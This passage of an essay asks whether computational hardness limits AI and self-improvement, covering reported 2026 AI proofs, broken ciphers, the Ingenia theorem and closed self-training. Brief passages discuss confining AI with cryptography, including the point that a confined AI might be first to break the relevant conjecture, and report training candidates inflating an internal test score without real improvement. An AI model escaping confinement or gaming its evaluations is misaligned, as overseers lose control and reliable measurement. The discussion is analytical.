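The two also disagreed about whether people could stop a machine from avoiding the hard problem. The theorist imagined two devices, joined by a wire, that run only a text editor and an encryption program. To read the messages, even a superintelligence would have to break the cipher or reach one of the devices. Gwern replied that real systems are badly built and that attackers target the devices. He conceded that an AI could not find a modern key by trying every possible one. Both points are right. The cipher doesn't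 make the messages safe, but it forces an attacker to use methods that people can watch for and guard against.

An objector can also argue that the easy gains have already been made. Evolution shaped human intuition over millions of years, companies have trained AI on most of what people have written, and the remaining problems may have no structure to exploit. The mathematical results of 2026 count strongly against the claim that people had already made the easy gains. If they had done so in mathematics, we would not expect machines to have settled a third of its most-discussed problems in six months. Evolution also hardly selected people for skill at number theory or at guessing protein shapes, so it is unsurprising that they left a lot undiscovered in those fields.

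The argument is harder to dismiss when applied to the AI systems themselves. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about 3,600 of the problems it attempted, and nobody knows how many of those could be solved with more computing or a better model. Leech and colleagues infer that the zeta-function result, which OpenAI did not produce by its standard procedure, took far more than three hours of computing.

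### Telling in advance

A problem's complexity class is a poor guide to whether a machine can avoid it, since the satellite formula and the random one belong to the same class. The source of the inputs is a better guide. Evolution, road-builders and mathematicians all leave patterns in their products that a program can learn. A random key has no such pattern, and an opponent who chooses the inputs can keep removing whatever pattern a program relies on.

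Quick checking also helps, because a machine can then make many attempts and learn from the ones that work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, for example, consists of questions whose proposed answers a computer program can verify. But quick checking is not enough if a nearly right answer looks no better than a bad one, because the program then can't improve step by step. Ciphers are deliberately designed this way. Anyone who has a message and its encrypted form can test a guessed key instantly, but a key with 127 of its 128 bits right produces gibberish, just as a completely wrong one does. A protein model with one misplaced loop, by contrast, is still mostly right, and a good delivery route with one bad turn is still good, so a program can improve such answers gradually.

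| Problem | Patterns in the inputs | Does a nearly right answer help? | Source of feedback | Progress |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Shapes of natural proteins | Strong, from evolution | Yes | Laboratory structures | Good for single, stable shapes |
| Open mathematical problems | Strong, from mathematicians' choices | Sometimes, through lemmas | Proof checkers and known proofs | Many solved, most still open |
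| Exact energies of large molecules | Some, from physics | Yes, for many purposes | Few exact answers | Useful approximations only |
| Random formulas near the critical ratio | Very weak | Sometimes | Quick test of a proposed solution | Poor beyond a few hundred variables |
| Guessing a random 128-bit key | None | No | Quick test of a guess | None |

These rules of thumb are easy to fit to cases whose outcome is already known. But they would probably have worked on Naam's examples even without hindsight. In 2014 biologists already had a large archive of protein structures, a regular blind competition and a good idea of how related sequences reveal contacts, while chemists had nothing comparable for exact energies.

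Dean and Naibo called for a more rigorous account of "natural case complexity", which would weight each statement by how likely mathematicians are to formulate it or find it important. Rabin had pointed out the need for such an account in 1974, but they knew of no systematic attempt to provide one. Without it, the fact that a general problem is NP-hard does not show that a superintelligence could not design a certain drug or weapon, because the cases that matter may not be hard. There is also no proof that a way around the problem must exist.

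## How much is proved about what cannot be computed quickly?

Adams correctly describes results about hardness as settled theorems, but most of them are conditional. The travelling salesman problem has no polynomial-time method unless P equals NP, and nobody has proved that P and NP differ. Unconditional lower bounds, which prove that no method can solve a problem in fewer than a stated number of steps, are much rarer. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved several new ones and disproved several limits that theorists had believed in without proof.

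### Limits that need no assumptions

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that computers can solve more problems when they have more time, a result called the time hierarchy theorem. For example, if n is the length of the input, there is a yes-or-no problem that a program can solve in n³ steps but not in n². To construct one, let D be a program whose input is the text of another program. D runs that program on the same text for up to n² steps and gives the opposite answer. Suppose some program E solves the same problem as D within n² steps. Given the text of E, D runs E to the end and gives the opposite answer, so E gets that case wrong. D needs somewhat more than n² steps because simulation adds overhead, but n³ is enough when the text is long, and adding comments can make E long enough without changing its answers. Theorists call this kind of argument diagonalization.

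The same argument proves that some problems take exponential time and have no polynomial-time method. D's problem is artificial, but reductions extend the result to more natural ones. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed how to translate any exponential-time computation into a position on a sufficiently large chessboard, so that White can force a win exactly when the computation outputs yes. A fast method for judging such positions would solve every exponential-time problem fast, which the hierarchy theorem rules out. So generalised chess is hard whether or not P equals NP, though this result relies on elaborate positions that imitate a computer, on boards of unlimited size.

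The class NP lies between these extremes. It contains P, and a program can solve any problem in NP in exponential time by trying every possible solution. Since P is smaller than the class of exponential-time problems, NP must be larger than P, smaller than the exponential class, or both. Nobody has proved which.

The n log n limit on sorting by comparisons is more exact, but it covers fewer methods. Sorting five items sometimes takes seven comparisons, because six can distinguish at most 64 of the 120 possible orders. Seven are always enough. For large n, standard methods come very close to the limit.

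### Why stronger proofs are so rare

Theorists often study circuits, which are fixed networks of gates that each combine two bits into one. In 1949 Claude Shannon showed that almost every function of n bits needs about 2ⁿ/n gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits. For 1,000 bits, that is about 10²⁹⁸ gates. Yet by 2022 the best general lower bound proved for any explicitly described function was only about 3.1n, or 3,100 gates for 1,000 bits. To prove P ≠ NP through circuits, someone would have to show that some problem in NP needs a number of gates that grows faster than any fixed power of n.

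OpenAI may have raised this record in November 2026. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an OpenAI paper includes a lower bound that grows faster than n for testing whether a list contains a repeated item. The bound covers a special type of network. The auditors proved by computer that ordinary circuits translate into such networks, so the bound also applies to circuits if OpenAI's statement about the networks holds. Nobody has calculated how much faster than n the bound grows.

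Progress has been slow partly because theorists have proved that their usual methods can't succeed. In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay identified the first such barrier, relativization. They imagined giving every program access to the same black box, which instantly answers questions of one kind. The argument about D still works, because D can consult the box whenever the program it is simulating does. Any proof that relied only on such simulation would also hold with every box. But P equals NP with some boxes and not with others, so no such proof can settle whether P equals NP.

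Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described another barrier, natural proofs, in 1994. Most lower bounds for circuits rely on a property that functions with small circuits lack and nearly all random functions have. In typical proofs, a program can also test for the property quickly, given a table of the function's values. Modern cryptography relies on functions that have small circuits but look random to every fast test. A fast test for the property would distinguish these functions from random ones and so break the ciphers that use them. So if those ciphers are secure, no proof of this type can show that a problem in NP needs very large circuits.

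Neither barrier is evidence that P equals NP. There would be no proof that the two classes differ if they were equal, but the barriers would make a proof hard to find even if they do differ, so the absence of a proof is very weak evidence either way. It could become stronger evidence that they are equal if AI systems became good at proving lower bounds and still could not prove that P and NP differ.

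### Trusted conjectures that failed

Because theorists could prove so little, they relied on conjectures. The theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), admitted that nobody could be completely confident in the stronger ones, but thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them in the near future. Nobody disproved them for about ten years.

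Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, drafted a post around 2024 on why he believed three of these conjectures. His main reason was that many people had looked for faster methods and failed. He published the draft in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), after AI systems had refuted all three within a month.

A clever method can find three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero in about n² steps, and theorists conjectured that no method could reduce the exponent. Anthropic's model found one that takes n^1.9992 steps. It also reduced the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. Gasarch suggested a new conjecture for the first problem, with a limit of n^1.5, though an AI might disprove that too.

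The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the most important of the three. It held that deciding whether a formula with n variables and three variables in each clause can be made true takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. OpenAI's method takes about 2^(n log log n/√(log n)) steps, ignoring a constant in the exponent. If that constant were 1, the method would be faster than the best earlier one, which takes about 1.307ⁿ steps, only for formulas with more than 10¹⁶⁰ variables.

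The new method also applies only to formulas whose clauses have a fixed maximum length. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), it doesn't improve on existing methods for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into a formula creates too many variables. The best exact method that works for every set of distances still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities. Many other limits that theorists had derived from the hypothesis have lost that support, but they may still be true.

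These failures are weak evidence against P ≠ NP. That conjecture has better support, because a fast method for one NP-complete problem would also solve thousands of others that people have attacked separately. Gasarch found this more convincing than the many failed attempts on any single problem, and regretted that the other conjectures lacked similar support. For example, only 15 to 20 problems are known to be equivalent to the problem about three numbers.

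Other unproved beliefs turned out to be correct. Gasarch had also believed the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the hardness of approximation, and OpenAI proved it in October.

### The Fourier transform and multiplication

The Fourier transform converts N samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of N frequencies. Calculating each frequency separately takes about N² steps. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which takes about N log N steps because it reuses intermediate results. It became one of the most widely used algorithms.

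In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that the fast Fourier transform is nearly optimal for a restricted type of calculation. Each step multiplies two earlier values by constants no larger than 1 in size and adds the results. His proof uses the determinant, a number that a standard formula assigns to a square grid of numbers. Each step can at most double the largest determinant among the grids that describe the calculation so far. The grid for the Fourier transform has a determinant of size N^(N/2), so reaching it takes at least log₂(N^(N/2)) = (N/2) log₂ N steps, about half as many as the fast Fourier transform takes.

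The proof doesn't apply if the constants can be larger. The same gap existed for multiplying two n-digit numbers, where the best method took about n log n steps and nobody had proved that fewer were impossible. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated methods that beat n log n for both problems. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, wrote that this result, unlike most of the release's other remarkable results, was not even supposed to be true.

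The first improvement for multiplication was tiny. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists a running time of n(log n)^(1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵). Ignoring constants, this would halve the work compared with n log n only for numbers so long that the logarithm of their length has more than 10⁵⁴ digits.

On 24 November OpenAI essentially settled how many steps a linear circuit needs to compute the Fourier transform. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that each step in such a circuit forms a weighted sum of two earlier values, using constants of any size. The transform needs at least a constant times N√(log N) steps, and another proof in the same paper shows that N(log N)^(1/2 + ε) steps are enough for any ε > 0. To prove the lower bound, OpenAI showed that a smaller circuit would make it possible to write a certain grid of numbers as the sum of a very repetitive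 grid and a nearly empty one, which is impossible for the Fourier transform.

For N = 2²⁰, or about a million samples, log₂ N is 20 and its square root is about 4.5. The old formula gives 21 million steps and the new one 4.7 million, so the saving is at most about 4.5-fold if the hidden constants are equal. At a trillion samples it is only 6.3-fold. A real program might gain nothing, because the model doesn't count the time spent moving data in memory, and the new circuits need constants larger than 1, which can magnify rounding errors.

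This supports the objectors in one respect. Within this model, no intelligence can do much better on a million samples than the fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, unless that algorithm's constant factor is far from optimal. But a program that isn't restricted to weighted sums may do better, and one designed for signals with only a few strong frequencies can find them with much less computation.

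On the same day, OpenAI settled how fast matrices can be multiplied, the operation that takes up most of the computing time in neural networks. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps to multiply two n × n matrices. Many theorists expected that the best possible method would take little more than n², the time needed to write down the answer. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, so the true limit is stricter than those theorists expected. This limit doesn't yet constrain AI developers, because their programs mostly use versions of the n³ method.

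### A new lower bound: VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved Leslie Valiant's 1970s conjecture about the permanent of an n × n grid of numbers. There are n! ways to choose one number from each row without using the same column twice. The permanent is the sum of the products of the numbers in each choice. The determinant is the same sum, but with half the products subtracted instead of added. If the rows of a 2 × 2 grid are (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc.

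The minus signs let a program simplify the grid step by step without losing track of the determinant, and so calculate it in about n³ steps. The best known methods for the permanent take roughly 2ⁿ steps. Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in polynomially many steps. Theorists write this conjecture as VP ≠ VNP and regard it as an algebraic version of P ≠ NP.

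Anthropic's proof, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), shows that the number of operations needed to calculate the permanent of a grid with n rows must grow at least as fast as 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c > 0. If c were 1, this bound would equal n raised to the power (log₂ n)^(1/3), which exceeds n³ only when the grid has more than 134 million rows, and n¹⁰ only when it has more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The bound outgrows every polynomial, but extremely slowly, and nobody has proved that calculating the permanent takes anything like 2ⁿ operations.

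Still, this is the sort of theorem objectors need, because it covers a natural problem, requires no unproved assumption and applies to every possible method of the stated kind. Its main limitation is that it concerns only exact answers. In 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a randomised polynomial-time method that approximates the permanent as closely as desired, provided no number in the grid is negative.

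The theorem doesn't settle P versus NP either, because ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply. Fortnow concluded that P versus NP remained far out of reach for people and machines. A day later Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. OpenAI had just proved that matrix multiplication takes substantially more than n² steps, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Both AI proofs of Valiant's conjecture also end with diagonalization, which Aaronson thinks is how they avoid the natural proofs barrier. But neither proof gives a method for proving limits on general computation, which supports Fortnow's caution.

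### Cryptography without proofs

In April 2026 Adams wrote that serious people are mostly not worried that AI will defeat cryptography, because complexity theory is a strong mathematical structure. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and installing a corrected version of the same cipher won't remove them.

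The companies did not name the affected algorithms. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and have restricted access to the findings. They promptly told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said pose no immediate threat to the public. They also said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which use different mathematics. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

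No theorem of complexity theory shows that these ciphers are secure, so Adams's confidence was misplaced. If P equalled NP, anyone could find a key quickly, so a proof that such a cipher is secure would also prove P ≠ NP. Even if P ≠ NP, the ciphers might not be secure, because a problem such as factoring could still be easy. The one-time pad has an unconditional proof of security, but it needs a secret random key as long as the message.

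The evidence that practical ciphers are secure is that experts have tried to break them and failed. Anthropic and OpenAI say that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attacks. This is useful evidence, but Gasarch had the same kind of evidence for the conjectures that failed in October. Newer systems have had less time to be tested. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum standardisation, in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

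Adams also proposed using hard problems to confine AI systems. An AI might find a weakness that its designers didn't know about, as has now happened with cryptography. The proposal has some value, since the companies' own remedy is to switch to problems that still appear hard. But it protects only while the relevant conjecture holds, and the confined AI may be the first to discover that the conjecture is false.

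### How much room is left for better algorithms

Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) gives the broadest historical record. They used 57 textbooks and more than a thousand research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for the same problem. About half the families had improved little or not at all since their first algorithm, while 14 per cent had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways.

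A family may stop improving because its best method is already close to optimal, or because nobody has had the right idea. The results of autumn 2026 include examples of both. The table compares the old and new formulas for problems of size 2²⁰, assuming equal hidden constants.

| Problem | Old growth | New growth | Possible saving |
|--|--|--|--|
| Three numbers that add up to zero | n² | n^1.9992 | About 1 per cent |
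| Shortest routes between all pairs | n³ | n^2.9995 | Less than 1 per cent |
| Integer multiplication (first improvement) | n log n | n (log n)^(1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵) | None measurable |
| Fourier transform | n log n | n √(log n) | About 4.5-fold |
| Matrix multiplication | n^2.37 | n^2.25 | About 5-fold |
| Minimum spanning tree | n α(n) | n | At most 4-fold |
| Maximum matching | n^1.5 | Nearly n | About 1,000-fold |

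A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Aaronson reports that three researchers, relying mainly on ideas from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, have removed a factor of α(n) from the time needed to find one. This function grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network that could exist. The growth rate of the running time cannot be improved further, because any method must at least read its input.

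A maximum matching joins as many people as possible in compatible pairs, with nobody in more than one pair. OpenAI's nearly linear method for finding one is among the October results Aaronson lists. It could save far more time than the others in networks where each person is compatible with only a few people. The previous best general method for such networks dated from 1980, so decades without progress don't show that there is little room for improvement.

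## Is building a better AI itself an intractable search problem?

Faster algorithms make AI systems cheaper to train and run, but designing a better mind is a separate problem. Some objectors argue that finding such a design is a hard search problem, so self-improvement would stall even if many other algorithms could still be improved. They support this informally by pointing to NP-hard problems in computer engineering. A group of cognitive scientists has published what they describe as a proof.

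### Hard problems inside chip and software design

Engineers who build computers often face NP-hard problems. A chip designer must place millions of components so that the wires between them are short. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, must decide which variables to keep in the processor's registers, a few dozen very fast storage slots. Two variables in use at the same moment can't share a register. Assigning registers therefore amounts to colouring the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that linked points differ, which is NP-complete.

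Engineers manage without exact solutions. Compilers colour most of the network with a quick heuristic and move the leftover variables to slower memory, so programs run a little slower than they could. In the mid-2000s several researchers found that the colouring step takes polynomial time if the compiler first rewrites the program so that each variable receives its value in only one place. Choosing which variables to move to memory is still hard.

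Approximate solutions can be further from optimal in chip layout. In 2003 researchers in California built artificial circuits whose best layouts they knew, and found that leading programs used roughly one and a half to two and a half times as much wire as necessary. Chips were nevertheless improving rapidly at the time.

The most an AI could gain by improving an approximate solution is also limited by how far that solution is from the best one. Suppose that wires cause half of a chip's delay, and that an AI finds a layout with wires half as long. If the delay in a wire is proportional to its length, the chip becomes a third faster. The AI can't keep repeating this gain, because the best possible layout sets a minimum wire length. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose programs and automatic tests to score them. In 2025 it found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines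 in Google's data centres, which is a packing problem. The new rule recovered about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity.

Hard subproblems of this kind therefore don't prevent self-improvement, but solving them better wouldn't add much to it either. Larger gains come from changes such as a new network design or training method. Anyone arguing that self-improvement stalls would have to show that finding those changes is intractable.

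### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to build such a system by machine learning under ideal conditions. Ingenia has perfect examples of human behaviour and may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists.

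In their formal version, a situation s is a string of n bits and a behaviour b is a string of m bits. Each example is a pair (s, b) drawn from a distribution D. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, Bₛ contains those that a person might show in situation s. The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, gives the engineer a size limit K and a way to draw examples from D. The engineer must find a program A, no longer than K, for which

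Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, so the program only has to beat guessing by ε(n). The learning method only has to find such a program with probability at least δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, provided they shrink no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. If d is 2 and situations are 1,000 bits long, beating guessing by one in a million is enough.

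The paper uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance to show that even this is hard. Each example is now a string of n bits with a one-bit label, and the solver knows that one of two cases holds and must decide which. Either some fast program of size at most k always predicts the label correctly, or no program of that size, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. Although the two cases are very different, the theorist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard.

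Now suppose that someone had a fast method M for AI-by-Learning. They could solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Run M on examples from the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, with K equal to k, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples and count how often it is right.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
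4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats guessing, and "chance" if it doesn't.

If M succeeds once in every hundred runs, it has a better than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 500 runs. About 200,000 fresh examples per program are enough to distinguish 51 per cent accuracy from guessing. M will very probably find a program that beats chance in the first case, where a perfect program exists, but can't in the second, where no program beats chance. The procedure takes polynomial time, so M can't exist unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised methods, which most theorists doubt.

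Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a single coherent capacity such as language. They call current systems "decoys" and expect their apparent resemblance to human minds to disappear under rigorous testing. They also argue that engineers could not build the capacities one at a time, because combining them would be intractable.

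Van Rooij and Guest returned to the subject in June 2026 with *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* about the traps in joining the two fields. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij repeated the conclusion more strongly, saying that companies could spend astronomical resources on training and still not get close to human-level cognition.

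### Human behaviour is not an arbitrary distribution

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a serious gap in the reduction, which uses D in two different senses. In the description of Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, D is the distribution given in the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. The theorem therefore implies that no fast method can learn from all such distributions, but it doesn't imply that no fast method can learn from human behaviour.

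The proof doesn't depend on anything specific to people, so if it worked for human behaviour, it would work equally well for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that neural networks have learned to classify. Guerzhoy points out that it would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones, which a program can do just by averaging the brightness of the pixels.

The theorem is also hard to apply to one particular distribution. As with the ordinary chessboard, asymptotic complexity doesn't measure the difficulty of a single fixed case, since a trivial "learning method" could ignore the data and print a program that works well for that case. A meaningful result would require defining a family of distributions that includes human behaviour and proving that no fast method can learn all of them. Even then, human behaviour might be one of the easy ones to learn.

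The distributions aren't completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to sample from them, and van Rooij has suggested that this restriction matters. Guerzhoy answers that it is far too weak. A fast program can produce the outputs of a cryptographic function, which are thought to be impossible to predict efficiently, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is similarly hard to predict.

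A defender could reply that people can carry out algorithms, including encryption with pen and paper, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy grants that no machine could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but doubts that this matters, because another person couldn't predict them either and we don't conclude that this person lacks human-level intelligence. Working memory also limits what people can calculate in their heads, and if the training data included their written notes, the algorithms would be easier to learn.

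Repairing the proof would also require a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. The complexity theorist Cristopher Moore, interviewed in Brain Inspired's *BI 240 Cristopher Moore* (2026), doubts that the brain as a whole is trying to solve the kind of well-defined problems that complexity theory covers, though some parts of it might be.

The paper describes its result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because real engineers have worse data than Ingenia. But it also makes Ingenia's task harder by requiring a method that works on every distribution. An engineer can choose a method that suits the data. For example, networks for recognising images usually apply the same small filters across the whole picture, because an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears. Theorists call such built-in assumptions inductive biases. A bias that helps on one kind of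 data can hurt on another, so a theorem about all kinds of data doesn't show how much a good bias could help on one particular kind.

Existing language models are strong evidence that human text is not among the hard distributions. If the theorem applied to human text, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the behaviour, no fast method could reliably beat guessing even slightly as texts grew longer. A typical model chooses from around 100,000 tokens, so random guessing would almost never be right, but trained models are right very often. They also usually predict better when they have more of the preceding text. Models may still make errors no person would make, as Van Rooij and colleagues emphasise, but they don't have to match people to beat guessing.

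*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced people, so if producing a human-level mind is intractable for any physical process, then either P equals NP or our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident. The accident is logically possible, since nobody would be around to discuss the cases where it didn't happen. However, evolution didn't learn from samples of human behaviour, so its success doesn't show that Ingenia's approach is feasible. Children provide more direct evidence, because they learn a language from the speech around them within a few years, though with brains that evolution has already shaped.

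Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable, and doesn't claim to have shown that machine learning will produce it. Their warning that a model can predict something without explaining it doesn't depend on their theorem. Guest compares AI models to tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone understood the cause. For superintelligence, though, prediction may be enough. A machine also doesn't have to behave like a person to outperform one, as AlphaZero showed at chess, so even a correct proof that imitating people is intractable would leave other routes to superintelligence open.

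### Why training works despite a hardness theorem

The proof of Blum and Rivest's theorem about networks with two hidden units helps explain why engineers can still train much larger networks. Suppose a teacher wants to split a class between two rooms so that no study group ends up entirely in one room. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete. Blum and Rivest showed, in effect, how to turn this problem into one of training a network.

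The network takes a list of pupils as input. Each of its two hidden units adds up its weights for the listed pupils and accepts the list if the total reaches a threshold. The network accepts a list only if both units do. The training examples require it to accept the empty list and every study group, and to reject every list with a single pupil.

If some choice of weights fits these examples, each pupil alone must be rejected by at least one unit. The teacher can put a pupil in room 1 if the first unit rejects that pupil, and in room 2 otherwise. If a whole study group were in room 1, each member's weight would be below the first unit's threshold. That threshold is zero or lower because the unit accepts the empty list, so the sum of the weights would also be below it. The unit would then reject the group, which contradicts the training examples. The same argument applies to room 2, so the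 weights give the teacher a valid split. Conversely, any valid split gives weights that fit, so a fast method for training this network perfectly would solve an NP-complete problem.

The difficulty disappears if the network has one hidden unit for each pupil. Each unit has a weight of −1 for its own pupil, +1 for everyone else and a threshold of −1/2. The unit rejects its own pupil on their own but accepts every group of two or more, so the network fits all the examples without any search. This solves the training problem but doesn't help the teacher.

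Engineers likewise train networks with far more connections than a minimal solution would need. They use gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. In 2018 and 2019 several groups proved that, under mild conditions on the data, gradient descent can fit a whole training set if the network is wide enough. The proofs assumed much wider networks than engineers use, but they explain why extra size can make training easier.

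A network can fit its training data without learning anything useful. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, and standard networks still learned to reproduce every label. Such networks do no better than chance on new photographs, because random labels have no pattern to learn. When trained on the correct labels, the same networks classified most new photographs correctly. The size of a network therefore explains why gradient descent can fit the data, but regularities in the data must explain much of the network's success on new cases. Theorists understand this success less well than they understand the fitting.

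The size limit K in the Ingenia theorem plays a similar role to the two hidden units. The reduction doesn't cover a learner that may produce programs larger than K, because a larger program might beat chance even when no program of size K can. But allowing larger programs doesn't always make learning tractable. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013) shows that, if certain random logical problems are as hard as they seem, even learners that may output any efficient program can't learn every small finite automaton (a simple machine that moves between a limited number of internal states as it reads symbols). The same conclusion follows if the RSA cipher is secure.

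### What experiments add

Those results concern learners that receive random examples. Learning is sometimes much easier when the learner can choose the examples. In 1987 Dana Angluin showed that a learner can identify a finite automaton in polynomial time if it can ask how the automaton responds to chosen inputs and can ask for a counterexample whenever its guess is wrong. *Learning sums of powers of low-degree polynomials in the non-degenerate case* (2020) notes that theorists know efficient methods for learning some types of circuit from such questions, but not from random samples.

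A box has 100 switches and a lamp. The lamp lights when an odd number of switches from a secret set are on, though each reading has a one in ten chance of being wrong. Nobody knows a fast way to find the secret set in large boxes of this kind just by watching the lamp as the switches change at random. But an experimenter can turn on each switch alone, take 21 readings and go with the majority. This takes 2,100 readings in all, and the chance of any mistake about the set is less than one in 1,000.

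AI developers can also experiment by changing one part of a training method, training a small model and measuring the result, so Ingenia, who only collects samples, is a poor model of how people build AI. Experiments don't overcome every obstacle. For example, cryptographers design ciphers to resist attackers who can choose the inputs. Experiments also help less when small models behave differently from large ones, or when the parts of a training method interact, because the effect of changing one part then depends on all the others.

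### Limits on closed self-training

An AI that trained only on its own output would face limits even if each training run were easy. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reviews several theoretical results about such closed systems.

One result concerns computability, or what a machine can compute given unlimited time. Under the result's assumptions, a system that revises itself finitely many times using only its own resources stays at the same level of computational power. To reach a higher level, it would need something like an oracle, an outside source of answers to questions that no program can decide. This limit is very loose. Deep Blue and AlphaZero are at the same level, and so are human brains if thinking is ordinary computation. An AI could go from a novice's ability to far beyond any expert's without an oracle.

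Hector Zenil's result about information implies that language models can't improve without bound by training on their own output, unless they keep receiving some signal from outside or can construct explicit symbolic models. Closed training can fail by losing rare facts. If a fact appears on average once in each training set that a model generates for its successor, about 37 per cent of those sets will omit it by chance. If the fact is missing from a successor's training set and the successor can't infer it from anything else, later generations can't recover it.

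A closed system can still gain skill through calculation. The rules of chess already determine which moves are best, so AlphaZero's games against itself added no information in the strict sense. But they made the consequences of the rules usable, and the result of every game could be reliably determined from the rules. In a position paper that Chen and colleagues discuss, Tom Schaul argues that a closed system can master any ability if it has informative feedback that matches the goal, broad enough experience and enough capacity. Such feedback is hard to get in areas without a reliable test. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement works best with strict checks such as proof checkers, and worst when a model relies on its own assessment of its work.

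The hardness theorems and the limits on closed systems make different assumptions about what the learner can get from outside.

| Result | Outside data and experiments assumed | What escapes the limit |
|--|--|--|
| Ingenia theorem | Perfect random samples, but no chosen experiments | Methods suited to the structure of particular data |
| Blum and Rivest's theorem | A fixed set of examples, with no new data | Larger networks and approximate fits |
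| Computability limit | No outside oracle | Any improvement that ordinary programs can achieve |
| Zenil's information limit | An outside signal that dies away | Continuing data or experiments, or explicit symbolic models |

AI companies' systems run code, use proof checkers, search the internet and learn from users, and people still choose many of the goals, so the closed conditions don't apply to them. As Chen and colleagues point out, none of these impossibility results limits what AI systems can achieve by improving themselves under human direction.

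One reported system, A-Evolve-Training, handled all of a model's post-training, the stage after it has learned to predict text. Over several weeks and four rounds, with no human intervention, the system proposed changes to the data and training methods, tested them and chose which to keep. The resulting 30-billion-parameter model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. Partway through, candidates began to set records on the system's internal test without improving on the external one. The system detected this and began counting unusually high internal scores against a candidate.

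People had set the goal and the range of options, so this was far from unlimited self-improvement. But the system only needed to find a training method that scored better than the last, not the best possible one. The speed of such a search depends mainly on how much computing time each experiment takes and how many experiments are needed to find the next improvement, and worst-case complexity theory doesn't determine either.

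## Can self-improvement speed up if each step is harder than the last?

An improvement can be harder to find than the last one and still arrive sooner, if the researchers' ability has grown by more than the difficulty. When AI systems do the research, each improvement adds to that ability. Several writers have modeled the growth of ability and difficulty with equations and reached opposite conclusions, mostly because they disagree about how much each discovery adds to ability and whether hardware can grow too.

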